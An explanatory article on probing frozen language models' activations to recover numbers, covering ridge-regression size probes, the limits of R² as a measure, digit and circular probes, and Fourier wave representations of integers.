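# Recovering task-relevant numbers from a frozen model's activations

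## What a probe reads and what counts as recovering a number

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece of text from the last list. When the text involves a quantity, such as a price or a sum, the intermediate lists often contain information about it, but in a form people can't read. Probing is the standard way to extract that information. A researcher runs the model on many inputs with known values, saves the intermediate lists, and trains a small separate predictor, the probe, to output the value from a list. If the probe also gets the value right on inputs outside its training set, the researcher has recovered a number from the model's internals. How much this shows depends on which number it was, where in the model the probe read it, and how the researcher measured the error.

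### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "2 + 3 × 3 =" as an example in its study of LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. A model first splits text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. If every digit and sign here is one token, the prompt has six token positions. Models differ in how they split longer numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit, as *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) points out. The number 123 therefore takes up three positions in Mistral, and the model has read the whole number only at the third.

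At each position the model looks up a starting vector for the token, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it, so that

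stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one position. Many papers call it a "hidden state", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" and "activation" interchangeably. In Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model that appears in much of this research, an activation has 4,096 entries. The model has 32 layers, so the six-position prompt above gives 192 activations to choose from.

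The choice of position matters because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens. The second "3" is therefore the earliest position that can hold the product 3 × 3 = 9. The answer, 11, has to appear in the activations at "=", because the model predicts the next token from the last activation there.

### A frozen model and a trained probe

Probing involves two sets of weights. The model's own weights stay exactly as they were, which is what it means to call the model frozen. Only the probe learns. The simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

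prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A linear probe for Llama-2-7B has 4,097 numbers to learn, compared with seven billion in the model. A nonlinear probe can combine the activation entries in other ways, for example through a small neural network.

The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the model so that training the probe would not change it. Their probes predicted the object in a picture. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

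In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language systems of the time assigned to words. They trained a probe to predict a number from its vector (71.0 from the vector for "71"), using a random 80% of the integers in a range, and tested it on the rest. The probes did well on unseen numbers inside the range. When the training numbers ran from −500 to 500 and the test numbers from −2,000 to 2,000, the predictions outside the training range were very inaccurate. In general, a probe's score holds only for the range its training data covered.

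### Three kinds of target

The most basic target is a number written in the input. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave models questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?" and trained a probe to output *a* from the activation at its last digit. Although the number appears in the text, the model receives it as tokens, and nothing in the token for 911 marks it as one more than 910. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. Distance in size and distance in spelling together explained about 73% of the variance in the ratings, and spelling alone explained about 21%. Distance in spelling is how many characters one must change to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are close. Since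 a number can be treated as a size or as a string of digits, a researcher has to say whether the probe should output the size, the logarithm of the size or the digits.

Another kind of target is an intermediate value that the model must compute to reach the answer. In "2 + 3 × 3 =" this is the 9, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Long multiplication has a chain of such values. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the product is 408. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, probed for these column totals (8, 10 and 4 in the example) in models multiplying four-digit numbers. They chose the totals over the written digits because a total determines the carry as well as the digit.

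Recovering an angle from a picture also counts, because no token states the angle. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated images in steps of one degree and read the angle from the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that converts an image into vectors. They trained one linear probe for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. A probe for the raw number of degrees would have had to output very different values for 359° and 1°, which are only two degrees apart.

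A probe can also read the number that the model is about to output. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, fed Llama-2-7B a series of numbers separated by commas. From the activations at the final comma, they predicted the number that the model would write next, before it had produced any digits. The labels were the model's own most likely continuation, or the mean or median of 100 sampled ones, so recovering the number did not require the model's forecast to be accurate.

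That last point is easy to miss in arithmetic, because the model's answer is usually the correct one. A model that worked strictly from left to right would answer 15 to the prompt above, where the correct answer is 11. A probe trained on the label 15 would then read the model's upcoming output, while a probe trained on 11 would test whether the activations encode the correct answer despite the model's mistake. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate tasks with separate probes. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues avoided the choice by keeping only the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results don't show what the activations encode when the model is wrong.

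### Fitting the probe

The procedure is much the same across the field, and the addition study by Zhu and colleagues shows it in full.

1. Collect activations with known values. They generated 1,000 questions for each number length from 2 to 10 digits, ran them through untouched LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, and saved the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Split the data. 80% went to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.
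3. Fit one probe per layer on the training part. They used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty discourages the probe from leaning on accidents of the training data. The target was the base-2 logarithm of the number, because raw values up to ten digits long would let the largest ones dominate the fit.
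4. Choose settings on the validation part. These include the strength of the penalty and, often, the layer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, for instance, fitted a probe at every layer and kept the one with the best validation score.
5. Score the chosen probe on the test part, which has played no role until then.

Only the held-out score is worth reporting, because a linear probe with enough weights can fit its training examples perfectly whatever the labels are. In the image study, a linear probe on the encoder output of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, has 4 × 729 × 1,152 weights, or more than 3.3 million, and only 144 of the 180 images in each set were left for training.

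A random split can also make the test too easy. In the same study, each set consisted of a single picture at 180 angles, so a typical test image was only a degree or two away from training images of the same scene. The small errors (under 3° on average in every set) show that the encoder's output changes smoothly and readably as a given picture turns, but not that one probe could read the angle of a new picture. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which studied objects turned on a turntable, used a harder test by splitting by object, so that no object appeared in both training and test data. Wallace and colleagues did the equivalent for text when they split by number.

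### Measuring the error

Four measures cover most of the literature.

| Measure | Calculation | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 minus (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the mean) | Asking whether the probe tracks a quantity across its range |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the gap between prediction and true value | Quantities with a natural unit and a fixed range, such as degrees |
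| Relative error | Size of the gap ÷ size of the true value, often given as a median | Values that span several orders of magnitude |
| Exact accuracy | Share of predictions that match the true value, after rounding if necessary | Integers, where a near miss is a wrong answer |

R² is the most common measure and the easiest to overinterpret. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0, though scores on held-out data can fall below 0. Because R² compares the errors with the spread of the data, a wide range of numbers raises the score. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, numbers run from two digits to ten, and their base-2 logarithms have a standard deviation of roughly 8.6. A probe with a typical error of 0.1 in the logarithm would be about 7% off on the actual number and still score above 0.999. In the published results, R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions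 at each layer were within 1% of the true number. A high R² can therefore show that the activations separate thousands from millions, but not that a probe can recover a number as exact as a bank balance.

Absolute errors have the opposite weakness: they grow with the range. With GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, Wallace and colleagues reported a root-mean-square error (similar to mean absolute error, but giving more weight to large misses) of 2.23 for integers up to 99, 13.77 up to 999 and 174.21 up to 9,999. Each is about 2% of the range or less, so the probe did not get much worse as the range grew. For angles, the error must also be measured the short way round the circle, so that a prediction of 359° for a true 1° is 2° off.

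Relative error measures each miss in proportion to the true value, so errors on 50 and 5 million can be compared, but a small miss can produce a huge relative error when the true value is near zero. The median error doesn't show how far off the worse half of the predictions are. Exact accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers.

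### Present, decodable, used, stated

Papers on this subject, and summaries of them even more, slide between four claims that need different evidence.

Knowing that a value is present in a model's activations tells us very little. The six tokens of "2 + 3 × 3 =" determine the answer 11 before the model does any computation, and in the strict sense of information theory, no later layer can add to the information in the input. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly enough to escape only from the photograph.

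A probe can establish that a value is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data from a stated layer and position. A claim that a value is decodable should specify the kind of probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a linear probe did poorly at predicting the number the model was about to write, while small neural networks did well in the deeper layers. The model went on to write that number, so the linear probe's failure did not show that the model lacked it.

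A probe can read a number from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Testing whether the model uses the number requires an intervention, which means changing the activation during a run and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Zhu and colleagues could read the input numbers at many later positions in the question, but replacing the activations at most of those positions hardly changed the model's answer.

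Finally, a model may fail to state a value that a probe reads easily. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes picked out the larger number 93.5 to 98.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right 50 to 70% of the time, and two of them almost always named the second number. The comparison slightly favors the probes, which were trained on the task, while the models had seen only one worked example. After fine-tuning on the same task, the models' average rose from 57% to 92%. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose activations outsiders cannot probe, scored 94% without such training.

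Wang and colleagues made a tighter comparison by training a linear probe on the same vector from which the model produces its answer, so that probe and model differed only in the last linear step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the answers of three vision-language models at telling small, medium and large rotations apart. When the task was to name the exact angle, the difference shrank to about one point, and both did badly.

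## Reading a number's size with a linear probe

Most attempts to read a number's size from activations use ridge regression to fit a linear probe that predicts the number's logarithm. These probes score highly but often can't distinguish 570 from 580.

### Ridge regression on a logarithm

Take n numbers x₁ … xₙ and the activation hᵢ that a frozen model computes at the last token of each one. The probe predicts log₂x with w·h + b, where w·h is the weighted sum of the activation's entries. Ridge regression chooses the w and b that make

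Σᵢ (log₂xᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible. Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising 2 to the power of the prediction turns it back into a number, so a readout of 9.15 stands for about 568.

The best weights have an exact formula. If each row of a matrix H is one activation and the vector y lists the logarithms, both with their means subtracted, then

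w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. A computer can solve this directly, so fitting a separate probe for every layer costs little.

If the probe were fit to raw values, the largest numbers would dominate the fit. A 1% error on 5 billion is 50 million, while a 1% error on 50 is 0.5, so after squaring, the first error counts 10¹⁶ times as much. In base-2 logarithms, a 1% error is about 0.014 bits for a number of any size, where a difference of one bit is a factor of two.

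A logarithmic target also suits the way models arrange numbers. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that the distances between numbers inside a model follow a logarithmic scale, with small numbers spread out and large ones packed together. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared logarithmic and linear scales for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences in the logarithm explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances between activations, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic scale fitted better in all 16 of the later layers, in both Llama and Mistral. In the title of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, "linearly" means that a weighted sum of activation entries predicts a number's logarithm, the only target they fitted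 probes to.

### What the penalty does with 4,096 entries

A probe on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B has 4,096 weights. With fewer examples than that, infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*. Cacioli ran into this problem with the 26 numbers, where even a ridge probe had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, which gave no reason to prefer one layer over another. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that any ridge penalty λ above zero guarantees a single solution, but 26 examples are still too few to determine 4,096 weights reliably, whatever the penalty.

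Having more examples than weights reduces the problem without removing it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why by looking at one direction at a time. A direction is a fixed mix of the activation's entries, and it is always possible to pick 4,096 directions along which the activations vary without any correlation between them. Ridge regression then gives each direction

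weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n).

The covariance measures how closely the activation's position along that direction rises and falls with the target. For a direction unrelated to the target, it should be zero, but in a finite sample it differs slightly from zero by chance.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. If the activations have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along an irrelevant direction, their chance covariance with the target is typically about 0.0001. Their variance is also 0.0001, so without a penalty the direction gets a weight of about 1. An irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of only about 0.01. Ordinary regression therefore puts its largest accidental weights on the directions where the activations vary least. If λ is 10,000, then λ/n is 1.25, and the weight on the low-variance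 direction falls from 1 to about 0.0001. A direction that tracks the target and has a variance of 25 keeps 95% of its weight.

Emneby and colleagues measured the effect of a ridge penalty on probes trained to predict the birth years of named people from Llama-2-7B activations. They used 8,000 prompts, 80% of them for training. They scaled the birth years to a variance of 1, so always guessing the mean would give a squared error of 1. Without a penalty, the probe's squared error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on held-out people. With λ at 10,000, it was 0.27 and 0.28. From training to held-out data, R² dropped from 0.95 to about 0.62 without the penalty and stayed at about 0.72 with it.

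The effect of a given λ depends on the number of examples and on how much the activations vary. Zhu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 with 7,200 training examples, and Yuchi and colleagues fixed it at 1 with 8,000, so λ/n was roughly 0.0001 or less in both studies. On activations like those in the birth-year test, penalties that small would affect only the directions in which the activations vary least. The usual practice of trying a range of values on validation data might have raised both studies' scores somewhat.

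### Numbers from two digits to ten

In the addition study by Zhu and colleagues, R² was high at every layer, yet fewer than half of the readouts were within 1% of the true number. Both can be true because the number of digits alone explains almost all the variance in the numbers' logarithms. These models have one token per digit, so a number's length is its token count. A probe that detected only the length and always guessed the average logarithm for that length would typically be off by 0.85 bits, a factor of 1.8. It would still have an R² of 0.99 on these data, because the nine lengths, from two to ten digits, spread the logarithms so widely. Getting half of the readouts within 1% would take an R² of about 0.99999, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

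In the earliest layer, the probe seems to pick up little more than length. Zhu and colleagues plotted readouts against true values for LLaMA-2-7B. At layer 0, the first layer after the token vectors, numbers of the same length got nearly the same readout regardless of their digits. At layer 10, the readouts were close to the true values across the whole range, but by layer 30 they had scattered again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model starts with a rough size based on length and then refines it.

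They also checked that the probes read more than the number of digits. For each question, they drew a random number with as many digits as the two in the question, never showed it to the model, and trained a probe to output it. Such a probe can still get the rough size right from the number of digits, but the probes for the real numbers had consistently smaller errors. As expected, probing for the second number before it appeared in the text worked about as badly as probing for the random number.

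Several other results concern precision:

- In eight-digit numbers, a probe could read the value so far at each digit (12 after "12", then 123 after "123"). The share of readouts within 1% fell as the number got longer, while R² hardly moved.
- LLaMA-2-13B was no easier to read than the 7B model. Mistral-7B gave the best readouts on every measure and was also the best of the three at addition.
- A small neural network with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear probe. The missing precision may still be there in another form, since *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered integers from token vectors far more accurately with a probe built on waves.

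Even a rough readout can be useful. Zhu and colleagues added the readouts for the two input numbers and compared the total with the correct sum. The totals were not exact, but in most layers they were never far off. The models' own answers became much less accurate at six digits, and were sometimes off by much more than the totals were.

### Two notations and real papers

In scientific notation, a number's length no longer indicates its size, since 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ have the same number of characters. For their comparison questions, Yuchi and colleagues built 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, each pair with one number in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. They first used a linear probe to predict each number's size from the activations at its last token. In Mistral-7B, a single set of probe weights, trained on both notations together, predicted size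 in either notation with an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of about 2.3%.

Training a probe on one notation did not produce weights that work for both. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. At the last token of 5.7 × 10², the model has just processed the exponent, which by itself fixes the number's size to within a factor of ten. A probe that relies heavily on the exponent would do well on other numbers in scientific notation but badly on decimals. When the training data contains only one notation, the fit does not favor weights that work for both.

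The scores were much lower on text that wasn't written for probing experiments. Yuchi and colleagues took 5,000 numbers from scientific papers, trained the probe on 4,000 of them, and got an R² of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19.06% with Mistral-7B. The probe must be fairly accurate on many of the numbers and far off on others. A median error of 19% is only a quarter of a bit. If the errors followed a bell curve, an R² as low as 0.51 would then mean that most numbers in the papers lay within a factor of about 1.5 of a typical value, which is far too narrow for scientific text.

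Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, and that the model may store their sizes along a different direction for each role, so that no single linear probe can read them all. The drop may also come from the probe itself. The 4,000 training examples are fewer than the 4,096 entries in the activation, and the penalty was light, so the probe could fit its training data almost perfectly and still have learned little that carries over to new data. Only a larger sample could show how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from the probe. The 2.3% figure has the opposite weakness, because Yuchi and colleagues attribute it to probes that had overfitted to one very specific prompt format.

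### Why 0.998 is not enough for 570 and 580

An R² of 0.998 guarantees little. For example, suppose the base-2 logarithms in a dataset are spread evenly over 13 bits, which would cover numbers from 10 to about 82,000.

1. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, here 169 ÷ 12 = 14.1.
2. An R² of 0.998 leaves 0.2% of that as the average squared error, or 0.028.
3. The square root gives a typical error of 0.17 bits.
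4. Since 2 to the power of 0.17 is about 1.12, the readout is typically off by about 12%.

The numbers 570 and 580 differ by log₂(580/570) = 0.025 bits, so the probe's typical error is almost seven times the gap. If the errors on the two numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, the probe will order them correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Ordering them correctly 90% of the time would require an R² of about 0.99999.

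The numbers in Yuchi and colleagues' pairs have two to nine digits, with each length equally common. For numbers distributed this way, the same R² would allow a typical error of 0.34 bits, or 27%. The median relative error of 2.3% is therefore a much more informative measure of their probe than the R².

### Training a probe on the comparison itself

Yuchi and colleagues tested the size probes on pairs of numbers, taking the number with the larger readout as the larger one. Accuracy dropped when the two differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than 0.2 bits, a ratio of about 1.15.

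That is worse than Mistral-7B's median error would suggest, since 2.3% is only 0.03 bits. One likely reason is that a median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. Another is that each pair compares a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation. If a probe reads one notation slightly too high, it will bias every comparison in the same direction.

They then moved the probe to the last token of the question, where the model has processed both numbers, and trained it to predict log₂(a/b), the log of their ratio. This requires only one readout instead of two, each with its own error. The new probe ranked the numbers more accurately than subtracting the two separately read sizes did, for every model and at every ratio.

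The most direct option is to train on the answer to the question. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability,

P(a is larger) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + c)),

where c is a constant, and training raises the probability of the correct answer. A pair that the probe already gets right with confidence adds almost nothing to the training error, so the close and difficult pairs have the most influence on the weights. A size probe, by contrast, has to get 570 right to the last percent even when the other number is 900.

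The previous section reported these probes' accuracy as 93.5 to 98.9%. In four of the seven models, they did much better than the size probes and, on close pairs, clearly better than the ratio probes. In the other three, they did about as well as the ratio probes. Yuchi and colleagues presume that the four models compare the numbers internally because the prompt asks for a comparison. If so, the last activation would contain the result of the comparison as well as the two sizes, and a probe trained on sizes would miss that result.

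Overall accuracy can hide failures on close pairs, just as R² can. If both numbers in a pair are drawn uniformly from numbers with the same digit count, only about 16% of pairs are within 0.2 bits of each other. A method that guessed randomly on those pairs and was perfect on the rest would score 92%. It's better to report accuracy separately for each range of ratios, as Yuchi and colleagues did.

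The practical lesson is to train the probe on the quantity the task needs, such as the order of the numbers for ranking or the logarithm for a rough price estimate. Neither is enough for a task that needs the last digit. The choice also mattered when Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models. Adding the comparison probe's error to the training loss usually improved the models' answers, but adding the size probe's error did not.

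### Probes compared with the models' own answers

The gap between these probes and the models' own answers, given after one worked example, varied from model to model.

| Model | Own answer correct (%) | Comparison probe correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 |
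| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 |

A good probe score does not predict good answers. Llama-2-7B has the second-best probe and the second-worst answers. The accuracy of the models' answers did correlate with the average probe score in the first three layers, even though those early probes were poor. Yuchi and colleagues speculate that when a number's size becomes readable only in the late layers, it is too late for the model to use it in a comparison, but seven models are too few to confirm this.

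Part of the gap comes from the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2-7B switched its answers too, because it always named the position that held the correct answer in the example. Its score of 50.8% therefore reflects copying more than number comparison. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five. But when the two numbers were within 0.1 bits of each other, the small models still did little better than chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75 to 85% right.

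The difficulty also depends on how the question presents the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. But when Cacioli labeled pairs of ordinary numbers A and B, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B was right only 50% of the time, while Llama-3-8B was right 99.9% of the time.

A similar gap appears in models that process video. *RepProbe* (2026) tested whether these models could count repeated actions in a clip, and trained a linear probe on about 1,000 clips to predict the count. On the clips with the most repetitions, the probe was off by 2.75 on average with Cosmos-Reason2, whose own answers were off by 6.35. With Qwen3-VL, the figures were 3.54 and 13.43. The models' answers tended toward number words that are common in ordinary text, whatever the clip showed.

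## Recovering exact integers from digit and wave patterns

Size probes are too imprecise to give exact integers. Yet language models copy and add three-digit numbers with few mistakes, so their activations must contain more than a number's rough size. Researchers have found this more precise information in two closely related forms, decimal digits and repeating waves. A probe designed around the waves recovers most integers from 0 to 999 exactly.

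### Why rounding a size readout fails

Recovering the exact integer takes even more precision than telling 570 from 580, because the readout has to be within half a unit of the true number. For the integers from 0 to 999, a probe with normally distributed errors would need an R² of about 0.999999 to get 90% of them right.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested how much this imprecision would matter in arithmetic. They fitted a straight line to the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An R² of 0.997 on these numbers leaves a typical error of 1.6, about three times the 0.5 limit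 for rounding to the correct integer.

Storing digits separately keeps small errors from changing an integer. If a model stores 120 as a single magnitude, 1% noise can turn it into 121. If it stores the digits 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1% error in each is too small to change any of them.

### Evidence for decimal digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes when adding seven numbers with a total under 1,000. Most of the errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For example, if the correct total is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. If the model relied on a noisy representation of a number's size, most of its errors would be small.

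The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units digit differed and 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, although a difference in the hundreds is a hundred times as large.

To look for the digits in the activations, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each decimal place. It arranges the ten digits around a circle like the hours on a clock, with digit t at the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)). The probe computes two weighted sums of the activation's entries, u and v, and training brings them as close as possible to the two coordinates. The readout is

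t = (10/2π) × the angle of the point (u, v),

rounded to the nearest digit.

The researchers gave each model the numbers from 1 to 2,000 one at a time, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. In Mistral's best layer, the probes made no mistakes. When the researchers put all the numbers around one large circle, spaced 0.18° apart, fewer than 1% of the readouts were correct. Probes for digits in other bases mostly recovered no more than 20% of the numbers.

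The design gives digit probes an advantage because they have trained on the digits of a new test number in other numbers. Before the test on 137, for example, the probe for the tens place has trained on about 180 other numbers with a 3 there. The result is still surprising for Llama 3, because its single token for 137 doesn't spell out the digits. The model must have learned them during training.

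Changing a stored digit can also change the answer. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it modulo 10, so moving the 7 in 375 gives 325. Levy and Geva did this while Llama 3 8B computed sums like 375 + 0, and the model wrote exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time. A similar change along the direction of a linear size probe worked less than 1% of the time.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov et al., 2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In the paper's example, a model computes 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activity of its units group with that group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. None of these problems involved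 carrying.

### Evidence for waves

The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so any part of an activation that tracks it must repeat too. Fourier analysis can detect this repetition by splitting the sequence of values that one vector entry takes for 0, 1, 2 and so on into sine and cosine waves. The period of a wave is the distance after which it repeats.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied Fourier analysis to GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. The model's vectors for number tokens contained unusually strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The same periods stood out in what the later layers contributed to the answer.

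One of their examples is "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108. A wave with period 2 favors all even numbers, and a wave with period 10 favors 98, 108 and 118 equally. A slow wave with period 520 favors numbers near 108 but doesn't peak exactly there. The sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 6% without the slow waves and to 27% without the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less). Removing slow waves from the feed-forward blocks led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit, while removing fast waves from attention led to errors smaller than 6.

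The waves came from pretraining on text. When the researchers trained the same architecture on addition alone, it developed no waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained number vectors and kept them fixed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves with a size. They modeled the activation for a number a as

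h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix with one column for each of the nine functions, fitted by regression. A straight line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2 points in the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the true activation. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.1, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. But the helix doesn't fully capture how the model represents numbers. On whole-number division, it did worse than the nine directions in which the activations vary most. Models also differ. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues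 (2026) found that wave-like directions carried 84% of the causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B uses its decimal waves even for quantities that are not decimal. For example, it works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition mechanism that it uses for ordinary numbers.

### A strong wave does not guarantee a readable digit

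A spike in the Fourier analysis doesn't prove that a model has stored the last digit, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution*. They proved that a linear probe can read the remainder of a number after division by T only if the vectors contain waves that repeat every T numbers. But they also proved that these waves can be arbitrarily strong while the best linear probe does hardly better than chance.

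For example, suppose one entry of the vector is the sum of a number's digits. Its average is higher for numbers ending in 9 than for numbers ending in 1, which creates a wave with period 10. But the entry is 10 for 37, 46 and 55, so you can't determine the last digit from it. Giving the tens digit more weight makes the entry's values for different last digits overlap further, while the wave stays just as strong.

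Fu and colleagues found the same thing in trained models. They trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of text and probed the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe on a transformer scored 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for identifying the last digit. The probe scored at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

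The spectrum can also change with the choice of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a clear spike at period 2 when they analyzed 360 numbers in GPT-J, but not when they analyzed 361. Accuracy on held-out numbers is therefore much better evidence than a plot of the spectrum.

### How three angles give 137

A wave with period 10 gives the units digit directly. A wave with period 100 is 37% of the way around its circle at 137, so its angle depends mostly on the tens digit and slightly on the units digit. Levy and Geva's digit probes would therefore also work on a model that stored only smooth waves, although a little noise could give the wrong tens digit for numbers at the edge of a decade, such as 130 and 139.

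Suppose a model stores numbers only as angles, with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. For 137 the angles are 252° (7/10 of a turn), 133.2° (37/100) and 49.3° (137/1,000). Noise shifts them, and a probe reads 258°, 128° and 55°. The number is still recoverable:

1. On the period-10 circle, 258° corresponds to 7.2, so the last digit is 7.
2. The last two digits must then be 07, 17, 27, 37 and so on. On the period-100 circle, 128° corresponds to 35.6, and the closest option is 37.
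3. The number must be 37, 137, 237 and so on. On the period-1,000 circle, 55° corresponds to 153, and the closest option is 137.

The options are 36° apart at every step, so the method works as long as every angle is off by less than 18°. With only the period-1,000 circle, the angle would have to be accurate to within 0.18°.

A probe can also do this in one go by giving every candidate number a score. For each period, it takes the cosine of the gap between the stored angle and the candidate's angle, which is 1 if they match, and adds up the results. Without noise, the scores for 137 and its closest rivals are:

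| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 138 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2.807 |
| 147 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 2.807 |
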